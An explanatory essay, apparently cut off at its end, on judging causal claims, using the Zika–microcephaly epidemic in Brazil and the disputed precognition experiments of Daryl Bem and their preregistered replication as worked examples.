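Unlike the opening of the Berlin Wall, which happened only once, a cluster of birth defects consists of many births, which researchers can compare with births of healthy babies. In August 2015, doctors in Pernambuco, a state in north-east Brazil, noticed a rise in microcephaly, in which a baby's head is abnormally small. Genetic disorders, toxins and infections such as rubella can cause it by disturbing brain growth, though some healthy babies also have small heads. By 12 December, doctors had reported 2,401 suspected cases across Brazil, 874 of them in Pernambuco. The country had previously averaged 156 a year, according to *Microcephaly in Infants, Pernambuco State, Brazil, 2015* (2016).

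Doctors were also the first to suggest Zika virus as the cause, according to *Still on the Brazilian Response to the Microcephaly Epidemic* (Ximenes, Miranda-Filho and colleagues, 2023). Laboratories had identified the mosquito-borne virus in Brazil in April 2015. Most people who catch it have a mild illness or no symptoms, so it seemed an unlikely cause. No infection had caused an epidemic of birth defects since rubella, more than 50 years earlier, and nobody had reported birth defects after previous Zika outbreaks on Pacific islands.

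Others blamed pyriproxyfen, a chemical that stops mosquito larvae from maturing. Brazil had begun adding it to stored drinking water in late 2014 to fight dengue. *A Possible Link Between Pyriproxyfen and Microcephaly* argues for this explanation, pointing out that nobody had previously used the chemical in drinking water on a large scale and that the earlier trials were too small to reveal birth defects. The Argentine group Physicians in Crop-Sprayed Towns spread the claim, and in February 2016 the state of Rio Grande do Sul suspended use of the larvicide. A third proposed cause was a vaccine against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough, which Brazil had recently begun giving to pregnant women.

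The virus, the larvicide and the vaccine had all been introduced recently, so the order of events could not show which, if any, caused microcephaly. It was also possible that microcephaly had not become more common and doctors were just measuring heads more carefully.

### Counting small heads

A common definition of microcephaly is a head circumference more than two standard deviations below the average for the baby's sex and gestational age. If head circumference is normally distributed, 2.3% of babies would fall below that line, or about 65,000 a year in Brazil. The real share may be much smaller, depending on the growth chart, but the number of recorded cases could clearly rise once doctors started looking.

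Many babies in the early reports did not meet the definition of microcephaly. In *Pyriproxyfen and the microcephaly epidemic in Brazil*, de Albuquerque, de Souza and colleagues (2016) checked 719 cases reported around Recife, the capital of Pernambuco, against a standard growth chart, and only 295 (41%) qualified. Brazil also changed its official definition during the epidemic, and in late 2015 there were too few brain scanners to examine all the suspected cases.

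Brady, Osgood-Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) later avoided much of this problem in *The association between Zika virus infection and microcephaly in Brazil 2015–2017* by counting only babies who had both a small head and scans showing abnormal brain development. They found 2,791 such babies among 6.9 million births, with the largest concentration between November 2015 and May 2016. They estimate that about 645 cases would have occurred without Zika, with an uncertainty range of 149 to 1,854.

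Closer attention may have uncovered some cases that doctors would previously have missed. But if it explained the whole rise, reports of other birth defects should probably have risen too, and Brady and colleagues found no such increase. The test isn't conclusive, because the publicity was specifically about microcephaly.

### Two lists of criteria

In April 2016, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention decided that the evidence was good enough to call Zika a cause of microcephaly. Rasmussen, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) assessed the evidence in *Zika Virus and Birth Defects* using two lists of criteria, one for causes of disease in general and one for causes of birth defects.

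The general list comes from the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, asked when doctors may conclude that an association is causal. The decisive question for Hill was whether changing the exposure would change how often the disease occurs, which is a question about intervention. Hill proposed nine "viewpoints" from which to consider it:

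| Viewpoint | Question | Rasmussen and colleagues on Zika |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the disease among exposed people? | Met |
| Consistency | Have different researchers found the association in different places and by different methods? | Met |
| Specificity | Is the association limited to particular people and diseases? | Met |
| Temporality | Does the exposure come first? | Met |
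| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | Not applicable |
| Plausibility | Does present biological knowledge suggest how it could happen? | Met |
| Coherence | Does it fit the known facts about the disease? | Met |
| Experiment | Does the disease become rarer when someone removes the exposure? | Not met |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures have similar effects? | Met |

For the experiment viewpoint, Rasmussen and colleagues looked for animal studies instead of preventive action, and found none that had tested for birth defects.

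Hill warned that none of his viewpoints "can be required as a sine qua non". Few people who carry the meningococcus get meningitis, so a weak association can be causal. Milk once spread scarlet fever, diphtheria and typhoid, so requiring specificity would have wrongly ruled it out as a cause. A nineteenth-century essayist thought it ridiculous to blame typhus on the vermin in a ship's steerage, because the biology of the time did not support the idea. Hill meant the viewpoints to help people judge whether any other explanation is as likely as cause and effect, or more likely.

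Thomas Shepard, a specialist in birth defects, proposed the second list in 1994. An exposure passes if it meets criteria 1 and 3 and either 2 or 4. The others are helpful but not essential.

| | Shepard's criterion | Rasmussen and colleagues on Zika |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proven exposure at a critical time in the pregnancy | Met |
| 2 | At least two high-quality epidemiological studies that agree, with a relative risk of 6 or more | Partly met |
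| 3 | Careful description of the cases, preferably with a specific defect or syndrome | Met |
| 4 | A rare exposure that goes with a rare defect | Met |
| 5 | Birth defects in exposed animals | Not met |
| 6 | An association that makes biological sense | Met |
| 7 | Proof that the agent acts in an unaltered state | Not applicable to infections |

### Why the scientists concluded that Zika was a cause

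On the first criterion, the mothers' symptoms, laboratory tests and travel dates indicated that most were infected during or soon after the first three months of pregnancy. This timing was consistent with the damage to the babies' brains.

Two epidemiological studies provided evidence on the second. In Rio de Janeiro, doctors tested 88 pregnant women who had recently developed a rash. Of the 72 who had Zika, 42 agreed to an ultrasound scan, and 12 scans showed an abnormality. None of the 16 women without Zika had an affected fetus. If infection made no difference, all 12 abnormalities would fall among the infected women by chance only about 1% of the time. But the abnormalities varied widely, and doctors had not yet confirmed some of them after birth.

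The other study examined an outbreak in French Polynesia in 2013 and 2014 and found eight cases of microcephaly that nobody had previously linked to the virus. Researchers used these cases to estimate that 1% of infections in the first three months of pregnancy led to microcephaly, about 50 times the usual rate. Like syphilis in a patient with paresis, the infection rarely produces the condition but is very probably necessary in the cases where it does. On these figures, the probability of necessity is at least 98% if there is no confounding. Rasmussen and colleagues nevertheless judged the second criterion only partly met, because both studies were small and neither controlled for other factors.

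For the third criterion, they pointed to an unusual pattern. Many of the babies had severe microcephaly with calcium deposits in the brain. In a Brazilian registry, 11 of 35 babies had folds of excess scalp skin, as if the skin had kept growing after the brain stopped. This pattern is not typical of other forms of microcephaly but resembles fetal brain disruption sequence, a rare condition. A 2001 literature review had found only 20 cases of it.

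The fourth criterion relies on two rare things being unlikely to occur together by chance. Zika was not rare in Brazil in 2015, so Rasmussen and colleagues relied on cases in travellers. One woman spent seven days in Mexico, Guatemala and Belize in the 11th week of her pregnancy and later tested positive for Zika antibodies. Between weeks 16 and 20, her fetus's head circumference fell from the 47th to the 24th percentile, and scans showed severe brain abnormalities.

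Such a case is weaker evidence if many pregnant travellers caught the virus. Microcephaly affects about 6 in 10,000 babies in the United States, so one affected baby among 1,000 infected travellers would not be surprising even if Zika did not cause the condition. This case is stronger evidence because laboratory workers also grew live Zika virus from the fetus's brain.

Since criteria 1, 3 and 4 were met, Zika passed Shepard's test. Rasmussen and colleagues added that nobody had found another explanation that covered the rise in both Brazil and French Polynesia. They also argued that calling Zika a cause would allow health authorities to give clearer warnings. That was a good reason to decide quickly, but it did not make the conclusion more likely to be true.

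### The Recife case-control study

Better epidemiological evidence came later. *Association between microcephaly, Zika virus infection, and other risk factors in Brazil* (de Araújo, Ximenes and colleagues, 2017) reports a case-control study, which selects people with and without a condition and compares their past exposures. From January to November 2016, the researchers recruited babies with microcephaly at eight public maternity hospitals in Recife. For each one, they sought two babies without it from the same health region and with a similar expected delivery date, so that both groups were conceived at the same stage of the epidemic.

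| | 91 babies with microcephaly | 173 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-confirmed Zika infection in the baby | 35% | 0% |
| Zika antibodies in the mother | 70% | 57% |
| Larvicide in the household's stored water | 54% | 53% |
| Tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough vaccine in pregnancy | 57% | 70% |
| Mother smoked in pregnancy | 20% | 7% |

(The percentages for antibodies and the vaccine leave out mothers whose status was unknown.)

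After adjustment for smoking, skin colour and the vaccine, the odds ratio for Zika infection was 73. Its confidence interval started at 13 and had no upper limit because no controls were infected, so the lower limit is the more useful figure.

The comparison was flawed because, for ethical reasons, the researchers took spinal fluid only from the babies with microcephaly, and most of the positive results came from that fluid. Blood tests alone give a fairer comparison. They were positive for 10 of the 79 affected babies tested and for none of the controls. If the ten positive results had been distributed at random among the babies tested, the probability of all ten falling among the affected babies would be about six in a million, though this calculation ignores the matching.

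About two thirds of the affected babies tested negative for Zika. Some may have been healthy babies with small heads, but the virus and the early antibodies can also disappear before birth. The mothers' antibodies helped little because they did not show whether a woman had caught Zika before or during her pregnancy.

Neither the vaccine nor the larvicide was more common among the affected babies. The vaccine result is fairly convincing, since the researchers checked vaccination cards where they could. The larvicide result is weaker because mothers had to remember what was in their water and might not have known which product it was. The controls also came from the same health regions as the cases, where households may often have received the same treatment.

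### Places without the larvicide

Recife and its surroundings allowed a more direct test of the larvicide explanation. Of the 14 municipalities in the metropolitan area, 11 used pyriproxyfen and three, including Recife itself, used a bacterium that kills mosquito larvae. De Albuquerque and colleagues compared the two groups between August 2015 and April 2016:

| | Babies with microcephaly | Births | Per 10,000 births |
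|---|---|---|---|
| Pyriproxyfen | 93 | 13,412 | 69 |
| Bacterium | 202 | 24,681 | 82 |

In the terms used for single-case evidence, the pyriproxyfen explanation failed a hoop test. If the larvicide had caused the epidemic, the three municipalities without it should have had few cases, but they had slightly more per birth than the others. The risk ratio for pyriproxyfen was 0.85 (confidence interval 0.66 to 1.08), which is compatible with a small harmful effect but not with one large enough to explain an epidemic.

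The study compared municipalities rather than individual women, so it risks the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what happened to individuals from figures for groups. Frank, Faber and Stark (2016), in *Causal or not*, warned of the same risk when the main evidence that Zika caused microcephaly was that microcephaly had followed the virus from place to place. The risk is smaller here because each municipality used only one type of larvicide, so pyriproxyfen is unlikely to have harmed people in municipalities that used another.

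Those who blamed the larvicide pyriproxyfen said that Brazil was the first country to put it in drinking water on a large scale. If so, it cannot explain the earlier cases in French Polynesia. Nor does it explain the damage to a fetus whose mother had spent a week on holiday in Central America. *The larvicide pyriproxyfen blamed during the Zika virus outbreak does not cause microcephaly in zebrafish embryos* reports the laboratory result stated in its title, but zebrafish are a limited guide to human pregnancy.

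De Albuquerque and colleagues called for research into other possible harms of pyriproxyfen and did not conclude that it was safe. Whether it causes those harms is a separate question from what caused the microcephaly.

### Does medicine need a mechanism?

Laboratory work suggested how Zika could cause microcephaly. The virus readily infects neural progenitor cells, from which the brain develops, killing some and stunting the growth of others. Pathologists found its genetic material in damaged brain cells of newborns with microcephaly. Animal evidence was missing until May 2016, when several laboratories reported that infecting pregnant mice harmed the brains of their offspring.

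Philosophers disagree about whether a medical explanation needs evidence of this kind. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) reviews the debate to guide what doctors should expect from medical AI's explanations. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue that a causal claim in medicine needs evidence that the cause changes the probability of the disease and that a mechanism connects the two. A correlation may have no mechanism behind it, and a mechanism that works in a laboratory dish may have no effect in patients.

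Hill would not have demanded both. John Snow traced cholera to polluted water some thirty years before Robert Koch's work on the bacterium. The death rate in houses supplied by a company that drew sewage-polluted water was 14 times that in houses supplied by a rival with clean water. Hill also knew of men in a Welsh nickel refinery who had died of lung cancer at about 16 times the expected rate, although nobody had identified the substance responsible. In both cases, waiting for a mechanism would have led to more deaths.

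The mechanism mattered most to the case for Zika while the epidemiological studies were weak. It raised the probability that an infected mother's baby would be harmed, and gave no comparable support to the vaccine or larvicide explanations. After the Recife results came in, the case for Zika depended much less on the mechanism.

Other standards in Mattioli and Pelillo's review concern how much an explanation should include. Staffan Norell wants an explanation to be simple and plausible without reducing several interacting causes to one. Ren Zong Qiu argues that most diseases arise from a web of genetic, environmental and social causes, and that this gives doctors several places to intervene. A pregnant woman who learns that Zika virus causes microcephaly knows to avoid mosquito bites, but a health ministry can't tell from this alone why one region suffered so much more than another.

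### Why the north-east, and why not again in 2016?

States in the north-east reported up to 56.7 cases of microcephaly per 10,000 births, while other Brazilian states with Zika reported between 5.5 and 14.5. The difference over time was even more puzzling. After a second wave of apparent Zika infections in 2016, researchers expected more than 1,000 babies with microcephaly in the north-east, but fewer than 100 were born, according to a 2017 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by a group from Brazil and the World Health Organization.

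They suggested three possible reasons. Women might have postponed or ended pregnancies out of fear. Zika might need a second factor, present in 2015 but not in 2016, to cause microcephaly. Or many of the 2016 patients might have had chikungunya, another mosquito-borne virus with similar symptoms.

Fewer pregnancies can explain only a little of the shortfall. Brady and colleagues put the drop in the birth rate during the outbreak at 15%. To explain more of the shortfall, women who went on to catch Zika would have had to choose to avoid pregnancy far more often than other women.

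They also tested several possible second factors. For each birth, they estimated the mother's exposure to Zika, dengue and chikungunya from the number of confirmed cases of each in her municipality during the weeks of her pregnancy. They then tried 256 statistical models with different combinations of exposures and background factors. Zika alone explained the pattern best, and adding chikungunya, dengue or yellow fever vaccination did not improve the explanation. Combined with an infection rate measured in the city of Salvador, the results implied that infection during pregnancy multiplied the risk of microcephaly with brain defects by about 17, with an interval of 3 to 369.

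Brady and colleagues could test some rival explanations only weakly. They had no national data on pesticides in water, so they used a general index of water quality, and they used the density of farms as a proxy for a suspected cattle virus. They could not test whether a dengue infection before pregnancy made Zika more dangerous. Zika surveillance was also unreliable before December 2015, and by then many mothers of the first affected babies had already been infected.

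The simplest answer is that the north-east had more Zika. Suppose microcephaly with brain defects affects 41 in 10,000 babies when the mother is infected, as Brady and colleagues estimate, and 1 in 10,000 otherwise. A region where 60% of pregnant women catch the virus will then have 25 cases per 10,000 births, and a region where 5% catch it will have 3, even though the virus is equally dangerous in both.

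Brady and colleagues estimate that 94% of Brazil's symptomatic Zika cases occurred in the north-east. This estimate cannot be used as evidence that Zika caused the excess microcephaly, because they assumed it did when they calculated the figure from the number of babies with microcephaly. Antibody surveys, which are independent evidence, found signs of past infection in 57% of the control mothers in Recife and 63% of people tested in Salvador, both in the north-east. Such widespread infection would have left many people immune by 2016, which fits the small number of cases that year, particularly if doctors were mistaking chikungunya for Zika.

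This is now the best-supported explanation of the difference, but it is less certain than the link between Zika and microcephaly. To confirm it, researchers would need comparable antibody surveys from the rest of Brazil, which Brady and colleagues called for.

### Hill's viewpoints after causal graphs

*Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) compared Hill's viewpoints with three newer approaches: causal graphs, "causal pies" that show which sets of conditions are together enough to produce a disease, and GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence. The comparison supported four of Hill's viewpoints: strength, temporality, plausibility and experiment.

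Causal graphs show why the strength of an association matters. If Zika had no effect, a common cause could make the risk 13 times as high among infected mothers, the lower limit in Recife, only if it was at least 13 times as common among them as among other mothers. Larvicide could not have been that much more common among infected mothers, since about half of all the mothers reported it. But an even stronger common cause may still produce a strong association, so Shimonovich and colleagues advise considering strength together with unmeasured factors.

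A causal graph includes temporality, because no arrow can run from a later event to an earlier one. Experiments are valuable because randomisation removes the arrows into the exposure. Plausibility is easier to examine when researchers have to draw each step and each possible common cause, because others can then object to a particular arrow.

Consistent results are reassuring only if the studies do not share the same bias. Inconsistent results may reflect different conditions, as with the regions of Brazil. Shimonovich and colleagues therefore recommend asking whether a known difference between places explains the difference in results, since inconsistency counts against the proposed cause only when it is unexplained.

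Specificity is rare, but a related test is useful. Suppose researchers suspect that alcohol causes active tuberculosis, but worry that overcrowding leads to both drinking and tuberculosis. They can adjust for overcrowding and check whether drinkers still have more head lice. Alcohol doesn't cause lice, so if the association remains, the adjustment has probably failed.

Brady and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this test. Areas with Zika had slightly higher rates of several other birth defects, including extra fingers or toes, with relative risks of up to 1.5. Zika may cause some of these defects. If it does not, doctors in those areas may have examined babies more closely, but a bias of that size would explain very little of the association with microcephaly.

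The remaining three viewpoints become less important. A biological gradient is weaker evidence than Hill thought, because a common cause can also produce one. Crowding spreads tuberculosis, so if people in more crowded homes drink more, tuberculosis will rise with alcohol consumption even if alcohol has no effect on the disease. Shimonovich and colleagues found little use for analogy or for coherence, which is hard to distinguish from plausibility. On this view, the missing gradient barely weakened the case against Zika, and coherence and analogy, two of the seven viewpoints the case satisfied, added almost nothing to it.

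### Ticking boxes for a favourite

People can easily misuse Hill's list by counting how many of its viewpoints are met. Höfler (2005) objected in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* that researchers often treated the list as a checklist, and many still do.

In early 2016, the larvicide pyriproxyfen could be said to meet several criteria for a cause of the microcephaly, but Zika met most of them just as easily, so those shared criteria favoured neither explanation. Pyriproxyfen was in use before the microcephaly appeared, and the epidemic was worst in a region that used it. It disrupts development in insects, so harm to a fetus might seem plausible, and thalidomide provided an analogy.

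A count of criteria can also include the same evidence twice. Rasmussen and colleagues cited the infected progenitor cells under both plausibility and coherence, and the resemblance to rubella under both plausibility and analogy. If a finding is 10 times as probable under one explanation as under its rival, counting it as two independent findings would turn that factor of 10 into 100. *The long and winding road to causality* notes that Hill's and Shepard's lists also overlap, so meeting both adds little to meeting one.

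The criteria also leave room for leniency. Rasmussen and colleagues found the studies from Rio and French Polynesia inadequate for Shepard's second criterion but accepted the same two studies as meeting Hill's consistency viewpoint. A month earlier, Frank and colleagues had applied Hill's list and wanted more information. In 2017, *Does Zika Virus Cause Microcephaly* concluded that all nine viewpoints were met. New evidence explains part of the change, but Hill's list does not specify how much evidence each viewpoint requires.

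One remedy is to replace the broad headings with narrower questions and choose them early. *Zika Virus Infection as a Cause of Congenital Brain Abnormalities and Guillain–Barré Syndrome*, a 2017 systematic review, divided an adapted version of Hill's list into 35 questions about brain abnormalities, including some about alternative explanations. The researchers had publicly registered their protocol in March 2016.

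## Experiments that seemed to show precognition: agreeing in advance what would refute an explanation

Registering a plan in advance, as the Zika reviewers did, matters most when the people involved expect opposite results. Psychologists did after 2011, when Daryl Bem of Cornell University published evidence that people can sense events that have not happened yet. The surprising event here is the pattern of results. People may have sensed the future, Bem may have been lucky, or choices made while collecting and analysing the data may have produced the pattern.

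### Guessing before the computer chooses

In *Feeling the Future* (2011), Bem reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Most tested a well-known psychological effect with the order of events reversed. For example, people judge a pleasant picture faster if a pleasant word flashes just before it, so Bem flashed the word after they had answered. Eight of the nine gave statistically significant results, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 5% of the time.

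In the first experiment, 100 students each sat at a computer that showed two curtains side by side. The instructions said that one curtain hid a picture and the other a blank wall. The computer chose the picture and its side only after the student had clicked on a curtain. Each student did this 36 times. Some of the pictures were erotic, and Bem predicted that students would find these more often than expected by chance.

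The students made 1,560 guesses on trials with erotic pictures. They guessed correctly 828 times, or 53.1%, where chance would give 780 correct guesses on average. With the other pictures they scored 49.8%. On the erotic trials, the average student's score exceeded 50% by a quarter of the standard deviation between students (an effect size of 0.25). Chance would produce an excess at least that large about 1% of the time.

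If the pictures influenced the guesses, the effect came before its cause, so Bem considered other explanations. When a computer generates random numbers from a formula, the sequence is already fixed, so a clairvoyant student could read it. A computer that uses a physical random process avoids this problem, but a student might influence the process by thought. Bem got positive results with both methods and argued that only precognition explained them all. To check whether the random sequences happened to match people's guessing habits, Bem had the computer guess in place of the students, and it scored between 49.5% and 50.4%.

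### How ordinary choices produce false results

Luck alone is not a serious rival explanation. If each experiment has a 5% chance of producing a significant result by luck, the probability of getting at least eight significant results in nine experiments is about one in 3 billion. But the 5% applies only if the researcher chooses a single analysis before seeing the data.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured what happens when researchers don't agree in advance what would refute an explanation. They had a computer generate 15,000 sets of random data with no effect in them, and counted how often a researcher with some freedom of choice would still find a statistically significant effect.

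| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Test 20 people per group, then add 10 more if the result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

With a false-positive rate of 60.7%, eight or more significant results out of nine would happen about 8% of the time. Flexible analysis could therefore explain a series of successes that luck could not. (With the first three freedoms only, the rate is 30.9% and the probability is still just one in 1,800, so a researcher would need a lot of freedom.)

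Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with an impossible result. Students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who heard another song, and the difference was statistically significant. The first version of the report mentioned 20 students and an adjustment for their fathers' ages. The full version added that 34 students had taken part, that some had heard a third song, that everyone had answered a dozen questions, and that the researchers had checked the results after about every ten students. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was not significant.

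Bem's paper shows some of the same freedom. After an early experiment worked for women but not for men, Bem gave men more explicit pictures in later ones. In the second experiment, Bem changed the procedure after 100 sessions and then analysed all 150 together. Bem set a minimum of 100 participants per experiment, but that didn't determine when to stop. However, Bem reported several versions of some analyses, and they gave similar results. The paper doesn't show how many of Bem's choices depended on the data.

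### Two kinds of prior

Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) made a different objection in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*. The usual statistical test measures how improbable the results are under chance, but not how probable they are under precognition. A likelihood ratio compares the two. Precognition doesn't predict an exact hit rate, so one has to average over the possible rates, weighting each by how probable it would be if precognition existed. The resulting ratio is called a Bayes factor. Using a standard set of weights, Wagenmakers and colleagues found that the evidence for psi, the general name for such abilities, was "weak to nonexistent".

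In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, Bem, Utts and Johnson (2011) replied that these weights were unrealistic because they gave a probability of 57% to very large effects, although psi researchers usually report small ones. With weights that favoured small effects, Bem and colleagues got a Bayes factor of 13,669 in favour of psi.

The curtain experiment shows how much the weights matter. Suppose that precognition, if it exists, is equally likely to produce any hit rate from 50% to 100%. Then 828 hits in 1,560 guesses are only 1.2 times as probable under precognition as under chance, because most of those rates would produce far more hits. If the range is 50% to 56%, the same result is 10 times as probable under precognition as under chance. The narrower range seems more reasonable, since nobody expected students to find 90% of the pictures. Wagenmakers and colleagues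 replied, in *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, that their conclusion held when they varied the weights. Simmons and colleagues thought that Bayesian methods have many virtues but don't solve the problem of flexible analysis, because they give researchers more choices to make.

A second prior is the probability that precognition exists at all. Suppose someone puts it at 1 in 1,000 before seeing Bem's results, and accepts the Bayes factor of 13,669. If chance is the only other explanation, the odds in favor of precognition become 13,669 to 999, a probability of 93%.

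Now suppose that the same person gives a probability of 1 in 10 to the idea that flexible analysis would produce a series of successes like this one, and that it makes the results as probable as precognition does. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability of the results, relative to chance | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precognition | 0.001 | 13,669 | 1% |
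| Flexible analysis | 0.1 | 13,669 | 99% |
| Chance alone | 0.899 | 1 | 0.07% |

The results almost rule out chance alone, but they hardly raise the probability of precognition. Precognition was 100 times less probable than flexible analysis before the experiments and still is, because both explanations predict the same results. A larger Bayes factor against chance would not change that ratio. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that leaves no room for flexible analysis.

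### Early replications

Bem wanted an effect that any competent experimenter could replicate, "including a skeptical one", according to the Society for Psychical Research's *Feeling the Future Precognition Experiments*. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Feeling the future*, lists eight replication attempts, of which seven failed and one had mixed results. Ritchie and colleagues tried three times to repeat an experiment in which students seemed to remember words better if they were going to practise them after the memory test. They found no effect with 150 participants in total. Galak and colleagues also failed to replicate Bem's results.

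Bem and several colleagues later combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories, including Bem's own, in a meta-analysis also called *Feeling the Future*. The average effect was 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 in the original paper, and independent replications averaged 0.06. The Bayes factor in favour of an effect was about 5 billion, and seven of eight statistical checks showed no sign that selective reporting had distorted the results.

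These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Combining many studies reduces the influence of luck, but not the influence of a bias they share, and most of these studies had no preregistered plan. Like the earlier figure of 13,669, the 5 billion also compares precognition only with chance.

Preregistration addresses flexible analysis by fixing the measure, sample size and test in advance. Researchers can still explore their data, but Simmons and colleagues would have them report this as exploration or repeat the experiment exactly. However, one side may not accept a plan that the other side wrote. Wagenmakers and others ran a preregistered replication of the curtain experiment and found no effect, but Bem then objected that they had used unsuitable pictures.

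### The Transparent Psi Project

Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) asked both sides to agree on a replication of the curtain experiment before it began, to prevent that kind of objection (*Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*). They searched the literature for researchers who had contributed to the debate and recruited a panel of 15 who believed in psi and 14 who did not. Bem and Wagenmakers were both on the panel, according to the project's supplement, *The Transparent Psi Project* (2023).

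The panel members rated the plan from 0 to 9 for its general quality and for its protection against questionable research practices. The organisers had decided that they would count the panel as agreeing if both medians were at least 8 and the ratings varied little. The first version got medians of 7 and 8. The revised version got 8 and 9, and the believers rated it slightly higher than the sceptics did. The panel also saw the wording of the conclusions the researchers would publish for each possible result.

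The researchers planned to test the data at five points, the first after 37,836 erotic trials and the last after 136,080. At each point they would calculate a confidence interval for the hit rate and three Bayes factors with different weights, one using the weights that Bem, Utts and Johnson had preferred. They would decide for chance if the interval lay entirely below 51% and every Bayes factor favoured chance by more than 25 to 1, and for precognition if the interval lay entirely above 50% and every Bayes factor favoured precognition by the same margin. Otherwise they would continue, and if they reached no decision at the last point, they would call the study inconclusive.

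Simulations showed in advance how often each verdict would follow from each true hit rate:

| True hit rate | Verdict: precognition | Verdict: chance | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| 50.2% | 1% | 70% | 29% |
| 50.4% | 15% | 30% | 54% |
| 50.7% | 88% | 3% | 10% |
| 51% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

This was very nearly a doubly decisive test for an effect of at least one percentage point, a third of what Bem had found. It was a poor test for an effect of 0.2 points, because a real effect that small would usually be attributed to chance.

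Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people between January 2020 and April 2022. The data went straight to a public website, so nobody could leave any out unnoticed. The researchers counted every erotic trial completed before the stopping point, including those from people who left early, because someone who stops while scoring above chance would otherwise raise the average.

At the first checkpoint the hit rate was 49.89%, and all four tests favoured chance. Even with Bem, Utts and Johnson's weights, the result was 72 times as probable under chance as under precognition. In the invented example, this would raise the odds favouring flexible analysis over precognition from 100:1 to 7,200:1.

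The project refuted the claim that people score 51% or more in this experiment. It did not refute psi in general, and this limit was stated in the conclusion that the panel had approved. An effect might be tiny, or depend on conditions that nobody has identified. The project also did not show exactly how Bem got 53.1%. Flexible analysis is the most likely explanation for the series as a whole, but luck could have contributed to the result of any one experiment.

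A later audit found departures from the plan, which the researchers list in a correction to their paper (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023). For example, the computer had overwritten its record of who had logged in, and at least five sessions had restarted after a crash. The researchers acknowledge that such problems would have cast more doubt on a positive result. A negative result should be held to the same standard, but a handful of restarted sessions could hardly have hidden an effect of three percentage points.

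### Rescue hypotheses

A believer could reply that the experimenters' scepticism suppressed the effect. This is a rescue hypothesis, a claim added to protect an explanation after a prediction has failed.

Rabeyron (2020), in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, takes psi seriously and describes several such claims. The result may depend on the experimenter or on whoever looks at the data first, and the effect may fade when someone repeats an experiment. Rabeyron acknowledges that if minds can affect distant and future events, no experiment can separate the participants' influence from the researchers', and "there is no falsifiable claim". Rabeyron concludes that trying to prove psi by the usual scientific methods may make no sense.

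The physicist David Deutsch argues that good explanations are hard to vary. *Explanations as Hard to Vary Assertions* describes their details as fitting together so tightly that changing one ruins the explanation. Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, lists three marks of a bad explanation: it seems not to account for the facts, it conflicts with other good explanations, or it "could easily be adapted to account for anything". A conversation about Deutsch's ideas published by Naval gives the example of someone who says that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. If it doesn't work, they can say that perhaps it takes 1.1 kilograms. The claim is testable, but it includes no mechanism that fixes the dose, so they can choose a new number after each failure.

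Precognition is easy to vary for the same reason. Bem acknowledges that no theory explains how it would work, so nothing determines whether it should occur with erotic pictures but not romantic ones, or whether a sceptic in the room should prevent it.

Sceptics who answer every positive result with "there must be a mistake somewhere" have an explanation that fits anything, too. Kekecs and colleagues avoided this by drawing a risky prediction from the bias explanation, that the effect would vanish once they had removed the known sources of bias. A hit rate of 53% would have counted heavily against the bias explanation.

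### The price of a rescue

Bayesians reach a similar conclusion by comparing theories. Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, reinterprets falsification as a comparison in which a theory is rejected when it makes the observed data far less probable than a rival does. The probabilities of all possible results add up to 1, so a theory that allows every result can't make any of them very probable. A rival that specifically predicted the observed result therefore gains more support.

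Blaming a result near 50% on sceptical experimenters still lowers the probability of precognition. Suppose that before the project a believer thought that, if precognition was real, there was 1 chance in 10 that doubting experimenters would suppress it completely and 9 chances in 10 that the hit rate would be at least 51%. A result near 50% is as probable under complete suppression as under chance, and practically impossible if the hit rate is at least 51%. Overall, the result is a tenth as probable under precognition as under chance, so the odds on precognition fall by a factor of 10. Someone who decides afterwards that suppression was certain all along avoids this reduction only by using hindsight.

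Deutsch rejects this way of reasoning, holding that science does not assign probabilities to theories and that results agreeing with a theory never support it. On this view, a failed prediction creates a problem, but refutes the theory only if a rival offers a good explanation of the same facts. Deutsch also points out that the negation of a theory explains nothing. Bayesians can accept this, since they can compare several specific explanations, as the table does for precognition, flexible analysis and chance. Both approaches therefore judge a theory against its rivals. The Bayesian approach needs numbers that people may have to invent, and Deutsch's requires them to judge how hard an explanation is to vary.

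### Neptune, Vulcan and a loose cable

Some adjustments after a failed prediction are good science. Deutsch recounts that when neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, physicists did not abandon relativity, and the only good explanation turned out to be a badly attached optical cable. This was a rescue hypothesis, but physicists could test it by inspecting the cable.

Costa compares two older cases. In the nineteenth century Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. The pattern of the deviations matched what such a planet would produce and indicated where to look, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also turned by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers again proposed a planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit,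 but nobody could find it.

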